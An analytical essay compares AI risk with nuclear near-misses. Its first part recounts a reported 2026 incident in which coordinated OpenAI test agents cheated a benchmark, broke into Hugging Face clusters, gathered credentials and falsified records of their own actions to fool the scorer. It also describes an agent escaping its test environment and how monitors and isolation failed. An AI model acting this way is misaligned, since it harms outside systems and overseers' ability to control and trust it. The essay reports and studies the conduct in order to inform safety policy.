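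Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits an automated system that uses AI to pick out real threats among routine security alerts. Co-founder Thomas Wolf later said the security team first noticed many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. The company reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was behind it.

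Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and OpenAI did not know for about a week that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) first said that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, relies on a talk that OpenAI gave in August, according to which OpenAI realised the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Both accounts can be true, since an alert on 19 July exposed what the agents were doing in OpenAI's own systems, and the exchange with Hugging Face could then have linked that activity to the attack.

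The agents gained far more access than they used. They got administrator access to several of Hugging Face's computing clusters and collected credentials, but the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed related to the test or a similar one. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. The agents also used four accounts on other services, and they had administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster by the time the company began shutting down the tests on 19 July.

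METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, examined the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's request but without payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages through an improvised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. The agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours. Most then attacked Hugging Face to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. The agents tried to falsify records of their own actions, mainly to fool the scorer, and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

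OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that this effort was pointless, because the company's version of the scorer did not make the check that worried the agents. The company blames training that had rewarded elaborate cheating, agents that kept trying when a task looked impossible, and agents that adopted one another's goals. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and those problems made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Some agents refused to take part in the attack, calling it unethical.

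### What limited the harm

OpenAI's safeguards did little because it had not applied most of them. The company says the instructions and controls in its public products can cut the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. It also says its current monitoring of the agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The second claim deserves some caution because OpenAI improved its monitors after the attack, using what it had learned about this kind of behaviour. METR and Redwood did not assess the safeguards, so both claims rely on OpenAI's own account.

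The message board meant that one agent's way out could become every agent's. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way to escape. If the agents are isolated, about one will escape on average. If any agent that finds a way can tell the rest, there is a 70 per cent chance that hundreds escape. Making each agent 100 times less likely to find a way cuts the chance of a mass escape to about 1.2 per cent, but running 100 times as many agents brings it back to 70 per cent. Isolating the agents was supposed to keep one failure from becoming many, as independent sensors are supposed to do in a warning system, and it failed in a similar way.

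OpenAI responded slowly. A team had noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with an outage in early July did not know what this meant, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several such signs. Similarly, the engineer's memo about the Davis-Besse reactor had not reached other operators.

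That leaves Hugging Face's response and the agents' narrow aim. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Nobody had chosen the aim as a safeguard. The agents used their credentials to look for information about a test, but someone intent on damage could have used the same credentials to destroy or steal a great deal. Hugging Face ended the intrusion within days, but by then the agents had had time to do much worse.

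### Other incidents and their number

Companies other than OpenAI have had such incidents. According to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that a model under internal testing had gained unauthorised access, which the company realised when the model emailed a researcher who was eating lunch in a park. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their AI systems hacked into places they should not have.

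On 16 November California sued OpenAI. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 cases. IBTimes UK points out that this does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. Other incidents in the complaint involve Australian government websites and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. If the figures are right, outsiders knew of about a third of the cases. They still do not know how many tests OpenAI ran, so they cannot calculate how often it lost control.

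OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose even the attack on Hugging Face. Booth notes that the California and New York laws on AI incidents apply only to those that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Under that threshold, companies have to report only catastrophes and the very worst near-misses, but aviation learned most from the much more common incidents that harmed nobody.

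### Whether the attack was a warning shot

A warning shot is an AI incident of limited harm that people take as a sign of worse to come. OpenAI called the attack a warning shot for the company and for the world. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, called it a wake-up call and asked what to expect from much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one. An OpenAI employee who spoke to Booth anonymously said that from the outside it felt like a big warning shot, but that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while.

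Others reject OpenAI's framing. Cris Thomas, of the software security company Semgrep, told Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, that people had designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and kept going after the warning signs. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that only the attacker's speed and autonomy are new, and that the lessons for defenders, such as isolating untrusted code and guarding credentials, are old.

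These critics disagree with OpenAI about blame more than about danger. An accident can be foreseeable and still be a warning, as the burned O-rings were. Each side also has an interest in its version. OpenAI told NPR that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. The attorney general has to show that OpenAI in particular was careless. The evidence supports both descriptions, because OpenAI had left out safeguards it already had, and agents at other companies had also broken out.

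How much people can learn from this warning depends on how closely the next incident resembles it. Shah regards Covid-19 as a warning shot for natural pandemics but not necessarily for deliberate ones. Similarly, companies may become good at stopping AI agents that cheat conspicuously on tests but remain unprepared for agents that cause harm in other ways.

Some of these limits would probably not have held back stronger models. Hugging Face noticed the attack partly because it was noisy and clumsy, and a more capable group of agents could make fewer attempts and hide them better. Monitoring agents' written reasoning helps only while that reasoning shows what they are doing. But stronger models also help defenders, and Hugging Face used AI to detect the attack and to reconstruct it in hours instead of days. Whether stronger agents would have an equally narrow aim is harder to predict, because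 that depends more on their task and training than on their capability. A stronger agent might still search only for test answers, but it could do so in a hospital's network, where even a clumsy search can cause harm.

On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run escaped its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, as reported by IBTimes UK, OpenAI detected this within minutes, whereas in July it had taken about a week to learn of the attack on Hugging Face. But nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

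## What the two readings imply for coordination on advanced AI

People who work on AI risk argue about nuclear near-misses mainly because they expect the answer to show how people will handle advanced AI. In Buck Shlegeris's 2020 dialogue, people reassured by the nuclear record tended to put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1 to 10 per cent, and people alarmed by it at 40 to 80 per cent. He thought the two views were about equally common among people trying to prevent such catastrophes, but conceded that the optimists had recently argued for their figures much more thoroughly.

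### Two arguments from nuclear history to AI

The safety reading leads to an optimistic argument about AI:

1. Since 1945 nuclear-armed states have come through dozens of near-misses without a nuclear war, mostly because safeguards and caution worked.
2. They worked for general reasons: people take more care when more is at stake, and they correct faults that incidents expose.
3. The same reasons apply to advanced AI, because developers and governments can see how much is at stake, and because faults will show up in small incidents before they cause a catastrophe.
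4. Therefore people will probably avoid a catastrophe from AI.

The luck reading leads to a pessimistic one:

1. Since 1945 nuclear-armed states have come through dozens of near-misses without a nuclear war, partly because of factors nobody controlled.
2. The near-misses had general causes, such as rivalry, secrecy, haste and combinations of faults that nobody foresaw.
3. These causes are at least as strong in the development of AI.
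4. Nothing ensures that uncontrolled factors will turn out as well for AI.
5. Therefore a catastrophe from AI is likely unless people change how they develop it.

Settling every historical dispute about B-59 and Petrov would neither establish nor refute the third premise of either argument. The premises of the pessimistic argument also do not fully support its conclusion. Even if the nuclear record gives no assurance about AI, the risk could be low for some other reason, so the claim that a catastrophe is likely requires separate evidence about AI.

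Rohin Shah put the risk at about 10 per cent. He thought he might say 30 per cent if he became convinced that people had basically never managed this kind of coordination and that the lack of accidents so far was just luck. That change would multiply the odds by nearly four, whereas going from 10 to 80 per cent would multiply them by 36. His estimate would still be below the pessimists' range, so the rest of the gap presumably comes from other disagreements, such as how hard it is to build an AI system that does what its developers intend.

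Figures like these have since spread well beyond specialists. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the columnist Harford (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who thinks the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, called 10 per cent "not unreasonable" but said nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. A forecasting project involving the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which uses AI systems as forecasters, puts the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5 per cent by 2030 and under 5 per cent by 2050. Hubinger's figure averages more than 1 per cent a year and the project's about 0.2 per cent at most, although Hubinger is describing the worse event.

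The political scientist Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, applies the safety reading to AI directly. He lists people who expected modern war to destroy civilisation, from a British prime minister after the First World War to the scholar Hans Morgenthau, who wrote in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war. Their failed predictions, like those Gavin collected, are evidence mainly against people who are sure of disaster. The AI warning that Mueller criticises puts the chance of disaster at only 10 per cent, and if five independent disasters each had a 10 per cent chance, there would be a 59 per cent chance that none happened.

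### Differences that weaken the optimistic argument

Governments built nuclear weapons, but private companies are developing advanced AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) takes this contrast from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who thought companies competing for first place might give too little weight to national interests. Vaniver, commenting on Shlegeris's dialogue, describes the general problem as concentrated benefits and distributed costs. A company that wins the race keeps much of the profit, while nearly all the people who would die in a catastrophe own no part of the company. Vaniver adds that some people value everyone else's lives so little that destroying the world seems to them about as bad as dying themselves. A leader who thinks this way would take a risk with humanity that most people would take only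 with their own life.

The second large difference is that AI models can be copied. A former American nuclear war planner, writing in Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked because weapons-grade material is hard to make and fairly easy to monitor, and that "AI has no plutonium." Anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, can copy them. Suppose three companies hold a dangerous model and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a disaster with it. The annual risk is about 3 per cent. If 3,000 people hold the model and each has a 0.1 per cent chance, the annual risk is 95 per cent.

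It is also harder to check what another country's AI systems can do. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles measured neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI model is dangerous, and researchers who study the inner workings of models have not produced evidence that other experts would generally accept.

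The line between using and not using nuclear weapons is also clear. Everyone would know if a state used one in war, and any leader can understand the taboo against doing so. People use AI every day, and its harms range from a bad answer to an attack on a company's computers. The nuclear record counts as a success because states have gone 81 years without using the weapons, whereas companies earn money from AI only when people use it. Success with AI would therefore mean using it constantly without a catastrophe, and the nuclear record contains no example of that.

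Unlike a missile, an AI system may try to get around its safeguards. In the nuclear near-misses that best support the optimistic reading, a machine gave a false warning and a person doubted it. A speaker on a podcast from Lawfare, an American national security law outlet, makes the same observation when arguing against giving AI a larger role in nuclear decisions. By contrast, the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified records that people or other programs might have used to check them. Fujimoto and Benz also describe simulations with 12 language models in which some disobeyed their supervisor's commands by launching nuclear strikes. Those models are now old, and a simulation is very different from a real command post, but the result shows that an instruction to a model is a weaker safeguard than a lock on a bomb.

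AI also creates far more opportunities for something to go wrong. The longest list of nuclear near-misses averages about 0.8 a year, while California alleges that a single company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the whole industry had, for illustration, 1,000 incidents a year that could lead to a catastrophe, no more than one in a million could escalate if the annual risk were to stay at 0.1 per cent. At the nuclear rate, one in 800 could. Safeguards that stopped 99.9 per cent of incidents would therefore keep the nuclear risk below 0.1 per cent a year, but in this example they would let through an average of one AI catastrophe a year. Most AI incidents are probably much less dangerous than a false alarm of nuclear attack, so the comparison does not show that AI is the greater risk.

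The most serious weakness of the optimistic argument is that AI changes so fast. Kissinger and Allison noted that nuclear weapons evolved over decades, which gave diplomats time to negotiate about them. A record of safety is evidence about the systems that produced it, and those systems may be obsolete before the record is long enough to mean much. Suppose that the first generation of a technology has a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and that each later generation doubles the risk. The first ten generations have a 90 per cent chance of causing no catastrophe. The eleventh then has a 10 per cent chance of causing one, which the clean record would not reveal.

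### Differences that weaken the pessimistic argument

Much of the pessimistic argument depends on features specific to nuclear weapons, such as launch on warning, which leaves leaders only minutes to judge an alarm. Few decisions about developing AI are so urgent. A company that finds a worrying result can usually stop a test and spend a month studying it, even if a rival gains a month.

AI accidents also vary in size. Nuclear war has few small versions, and nobody would start one as an experiment, but developers can test an AI system in isolation, release it to a few users and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Harford sees an advantage in forecasting smaller disasters as well as extinction, because people can observe the smaller ones and may learn from them about the larger ones. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also correct a fault for every user at once, but it cannot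 do this for a model whose weights are already public.

The openness of commercial companies also helps, although OpenAI disclosed only some of its incidents if California's allegations are right. Unlike navies, companies face pressure from customers and courts to investigate accidents. Outside researchers were examining the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack within weeks, whereas the story of B-59 stayed secret for decades.

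*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's CISAC, calls it misleadingly simple to equate AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack, and warns that the comparison could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. If the worst harms from AI build up slowly, a record of false alarms and weapons accidents is a poor guide to them, whether that record shows safety or luck. Slow harms leave more time for correction, but people may find it harder to agree that something has gone wrong.

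Nuclear power may be a better comparison than nuclear weapons for some kinds of AI risk. Companies run reactors for profit, everyone wants to avoid a meltdown, and regulators have learned from small failures. The industry's record includes Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but no accident that threatened civilisation. A pessimist can fairly object that reactors cannot copy themselves or work around their operators, as advanced AI might.

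### Accidents and races

Shah's optimism mainly concerns accidents, which everyone wants to prevent, rather than conflicts, which some people may want. An AI system escaping its developers' control seems to belong with the accidents, since neither the United States nor China would gain from it.

But a rivalry can cause an accident that neither rival wants. Suppose that each of two companies values its own safe success at 100 points, the other's safe success at 50 and a catastrophe at zero. If both race, the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent and each is equally likely to finish first. A safe outcome is then worth 75 points on average, the midpoint of 100 and 50, so racing is worth 0.8 × 75 = 60 points. If one company drops out, the other can take its time and the risk falls to 5 per cent, but dropping out is worth only 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 points. Both companies will therefore race.

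Both would do better with an agreement. If each took its time and still had an even chance of finishing first, each would expect about 71 points. But either could gain more by secretly hurrying while the other kept the agreement, so each needs a way to check on the other.

The race also depends on what the companies believe. If they thought that racing carried a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe, it would be worth only 37.5 points, and a company would rather drop out. It would also drop out at a 20 per cent risk if it valued a rival's success at 90 points, because it would then get 85.5 points instead of 76. Better evidence of danger or less hostility between the rivals can therefore slow a race even without a treaty.

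This example partly supports each reading. Shah is right that shared interests make AI accidents easier to prevent than wars. But the B-59 incident showed that rivals who share an interest in avoiding disaster may still risk causing one. The optimistic argument is strongest for accidents inside a single company with no close rival, and weakest for a system that two governments regard as decisive in war.

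### Policies for each reading

An optimist should want companies to release AI systems gradually, report incidents and correct the faults they find. This works if early failures are small enough to survive, somebody notices them, they resemble later ones, and there is time to fix their causes before the next system is ready.

Resemblance may be the hardest of these conditions to meet. Shah distinguishes outer alignment failures, in which developers reward the wrong behaviour and the system learns it, from inner alignment failures, in which the system ends up with a goal other than the one that training rewarded. He thinks warning shots of the first kind do not help much against the second. OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face attack partly on training that had rewarded elaborate cheating, which resembles an outer failure. A company could remove every such reward and still be unprepared for a system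 that behaved well in training but had a different goal.

Incident reporting would be most useful if companies reported minor cases to somebody outside the industry, as pilots report theirs to NASA. If the reports also recorded how many safeguards each incident got past, regulators could learn how likely AI incidents are to escalate, early enough to act on it. Historians of nuclear weapons have had to work this out decades later from memoirs and leaked memos.

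A pessimist should want fewer dangerous trials, because this reduces the risk even when nobody knows how dangerous each trial is. One way is to agree on limits in advance, such as a test result that would stop training until outsiders had reviewed it. People who decide only after seeing the result have an incentive to explain it away, and each harmless incident makes the next one look acceptable. But NASA's repeated waivers before the Challenger accident showed that a written limit is not enough. Someone other than the managers who want to continue has to decide whether to waive it.

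The two policies can conflict, because gradual deployment depends on many small steps and a pause allows none. If computers go on improving during a long pause, the next system may be much more capable than the last, and developers will have had no intermediate versions to learn from. But gradual deployment without an upper limit eventually reaches the dangerous systems too. Developers could combine the two policies by taking small steps below an agreed limit and raising the limit only when evidence from those steps justified it. This would not satisfy optimists who think the limit unnecessary or pessimists who think the steps already too dangerous, but it depends less than either policy on knowing which group is right.

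Several measures make sense on both readings. Isolating agents during tests lowers the chance that one failure becomes hundreds. Outside evaluators can notice risks that a company has got used to. The nuclear planner in Townhall proposes audit trails, a named person who answers for the most dangerous systems, consent from two people before any irreversible action, and a legal power to shut a system down. Optimists can support these measures because they resemble safeguards that worked for nuclear weapons, and pessimists can support them because they leave less to luck. Both have reason to keep AI from authorising nuclear strikes, since letting it do so would remove people like those who doubted past false alarms.

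### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence for AI called mutual assured AI malfunction. In Fujimoto and Benz's summary, any state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance would face preventive sabotage by its rivals. The reasoning is that a state with a decisive lead might dominate its rivals or lose control of its system, either of which would threaten them. The planner in Townhall supports a similar threat to discourage reckless development.

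This proposal relies on deterrence, the part of nuclear history that optimists find most reassuring. But nuclear deterrence was stable partly because retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage would come before the danger, based on a judgement about what a rival's data centre was doing, and that judgement could be wrong. If governments misjudged two projects a year, answered one in 20 of these with sabotage, and one in 20 acts of sabotage led to war, the proposal would add a 0.5 per cent annual risk of war between states that have nuclear weapons. It might still be worthwhile if it prevented a larger danger, but someone who holds the luck reading has good reason to be wary of adding another way for a mistake to start a war.

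Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in a September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that developers should improve their models more slowly. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in every leading company, common safety standards among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. The proposal fits the luck reading better than the safety reading, though embedded evaluators would also help an optimist who wanted to catch small failures. The order of the steps is sensible because a company can admit evaluators on its own without losing much ground to rivals, whereas it may lose its lead if it slows down alone.

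In *AIpocalypse Now*, the historian Ferguson (2026) criticises the call for pacing. He treats the sudden agreement among rivals as a bad sign and thinks that decisions become less rational once everyone is talking about an issue. His worry about haste is fair, but it also applies to developing AI quickly because everyone else is. His better objection is that slowing down could delay benefits from AI, which might help to cure cancer. The weight of this objection depends on how long the delay would be and how much safer it would make the technology.

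Some powerful people in the AI industry oppose a general slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need one and cited Meta's delay of a model. His position fits the safety reading, because he expects each company to notice and correct its own problems. Self-correction works less well if a company that delays a model loses customers to one that does not.

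VirasoroVirtual's *Ro Khanna pide un tratado entre EE.UU. y China* (2026) reports that before meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping in September, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence where it was and that China's position was the same. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted oversight that would not stifle innovation and warned against losing the AI race to China. The leading American companies had asked for coordination with China to slow development. Trump and Johnson are mainly motivated by fear of a rival, and neither reading of the nuclear record can resolve that fear.

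Both men prefer to let companies police themselves, as Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reports. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). External auditors would be useful on either reading. But nobody can enforce the accord, and companies are most likely to break a voluntary promise when keeping it would mean losing the lead.

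Trump and Xi also agreed to a dialogue on AI, and Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the American government announced a channel for AI incidents. The channel resembles the hotline that followed the Cuban missile crisis. It could stop one government from mistaking an escaped American or Chinese agent for a deliberate attack, so it would do more to prevent a conflict after an accident than to prevent the accident. It works only if the government using it knows what has happened. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so in a similar case Washington might have had nothing to tell Beijing for days.

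### Khanna's call for a treaty

In September 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, went further than the accord or the incident channel by calling for a treaty between the United States and China. It would ban recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that trains or improves itself without people, and provide for monitoring of the leading laboratories. In IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, he argues that China does not want to lose control of AI models either, and that self-improving AI is an even bigger risk to a closed society. His argument applies Shah's point about accidents to diplomacy. He adds that nobody has the capability yet, so governments should act before any company develops it.

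VirasoroVirtual reports that Khanna asked three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, whether they would accept inspections by a non-governmental agency under such a treaty. He acknowledged that they were unlikely to answer in full. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, doubted that the Chinese government would honor an agreement. Khanna would start with a working group of experts from both countries to recommend safety measures and ways to enforce them. He called a planned meeting between the White House and technology executives a marketing exercise, and asked why anyone should trust companies with a profit motive to decide what is safe.

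He has also planned a domestic law, the Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards existed and would add criminal penalties, Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. A temporary ban is a limit set in advance, so it fits the luck reading closely. Defining exactly what the ban forbids would be difficult, because developers already use AI to write code and run experiments, and a company could keep a few people in the process without giving them any real control. The law would have to specify which decisions people must make.

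Inspectors could count advanced chips and measure how much electricity a data centre uses, but they could not tell from either whether a model was improving itself. The planner in Townhall therefore recommends that treaties restrict what outsiders can observe, such as computing power and military deployment, and dismisses inspecting every line of code. Such limits are more practical than a ban on self-improvement but less complete, because a company that found a more efficient method could reach a dangerous capability with permitted computing power.

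By December 2026 Khanna had reduced his treaty to five principles: a global pause on self-improving AI, a global pause on AI that exceeds human capabilities, mandatory kill switches, mandatory audits, and verification that China complies. EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI* reports that he accepted a comprehensive treaty would not come soon with Trump in the White House. He proposed that the United States and China meanwhile act to stop automated cyberattacks, restrict access to advanced models for biology, and prevent AI that exceeds human capabilities. The first two measures are much more realistic, because each government can impose them on its own companies and would benefit even if the other did nothing. In the same speech he called losing the AI race to China a nightmare, and someone who believes that will find it hard to accept a pause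 without very good verification.

### Whether nuclear arms control is a success to copy

An October 2026 essay on the blog Rim Country Gazette objects that Khanna and others have modelled their AI treaty on nuclear arms control as though the nuclear danger were over. It cites Putin's threats to use smaller nuclear weapons in Ukraine, Trump's threats against Iran and the decay of alliances. Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) also warns of a more dangerous era unless governments agree on new restraints. The Korea Times' *Scrap nukes before our luck runs out* (2026) argues that the calm after the Cold War was an anomaly. It says that unusually strong buffers hid a brittle system, and that AI and other new technologies have since shortened the time leaders have to decide.

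The essay nevertheless takes the safety reading of the past. It calls the nuclear record one of the great success stories in history, credits a series of serious American presidents, and concludes, "Our survival was not an accident." Its history is unreliable. It misdates the Cuban missile crisis to 1963 and Able Archer to five years later, and it claims that no president ever considered a nuclear first strike, although Kennedy's advisers studied one during the Berlin crisis of 1961. The argument is still interesting because it shows that someone can hold the safety reading about the past and be pessimistic about the future. If we survived because leaders were careful, our survival is weak evidence about what will happen when less careful ones replace them.

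Hindustan Times' *World leaders are losing their terror of nuclear war* offers a similar explanation based on fear. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev both dreaded nuclear weapons, and at Reykjavik in 1986 they discussed eliminating them all. The talks collapsed over Reagan's planned missile shield, but his secretary of state later credited the meeting with preparing the way for treaties that scrapped whole categories of weapons. Today's leaders seem less afraid. If fear produced the restraint, that is bad news for coordination on AI, because leaders in 1986 knew what had happened to Hiroshima, while nobody has seen an AI catastrophe.

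Nuclear arms control also had an easier standard to meet. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and most people count the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a success because they once expected dozens. If a single uncontrolled AI system could cause a catastrophe, a treaty that let nine states or companies build one would have failed.

These objections are strong against the claim that arms control solved the nuclear problem, but they do not show that a similar treaty would be useless for AI. New START was in force for 15 years before it expired in February 2026. Suppose an AI treaty lasted as long and cut the annual risk of catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The chance of a catastrophe in those 15 years would fall from 14 per cent to 3 per cent. Governments would still have to replace the treaty when it ended, which the United States and Russia have so far failed to do with New START.
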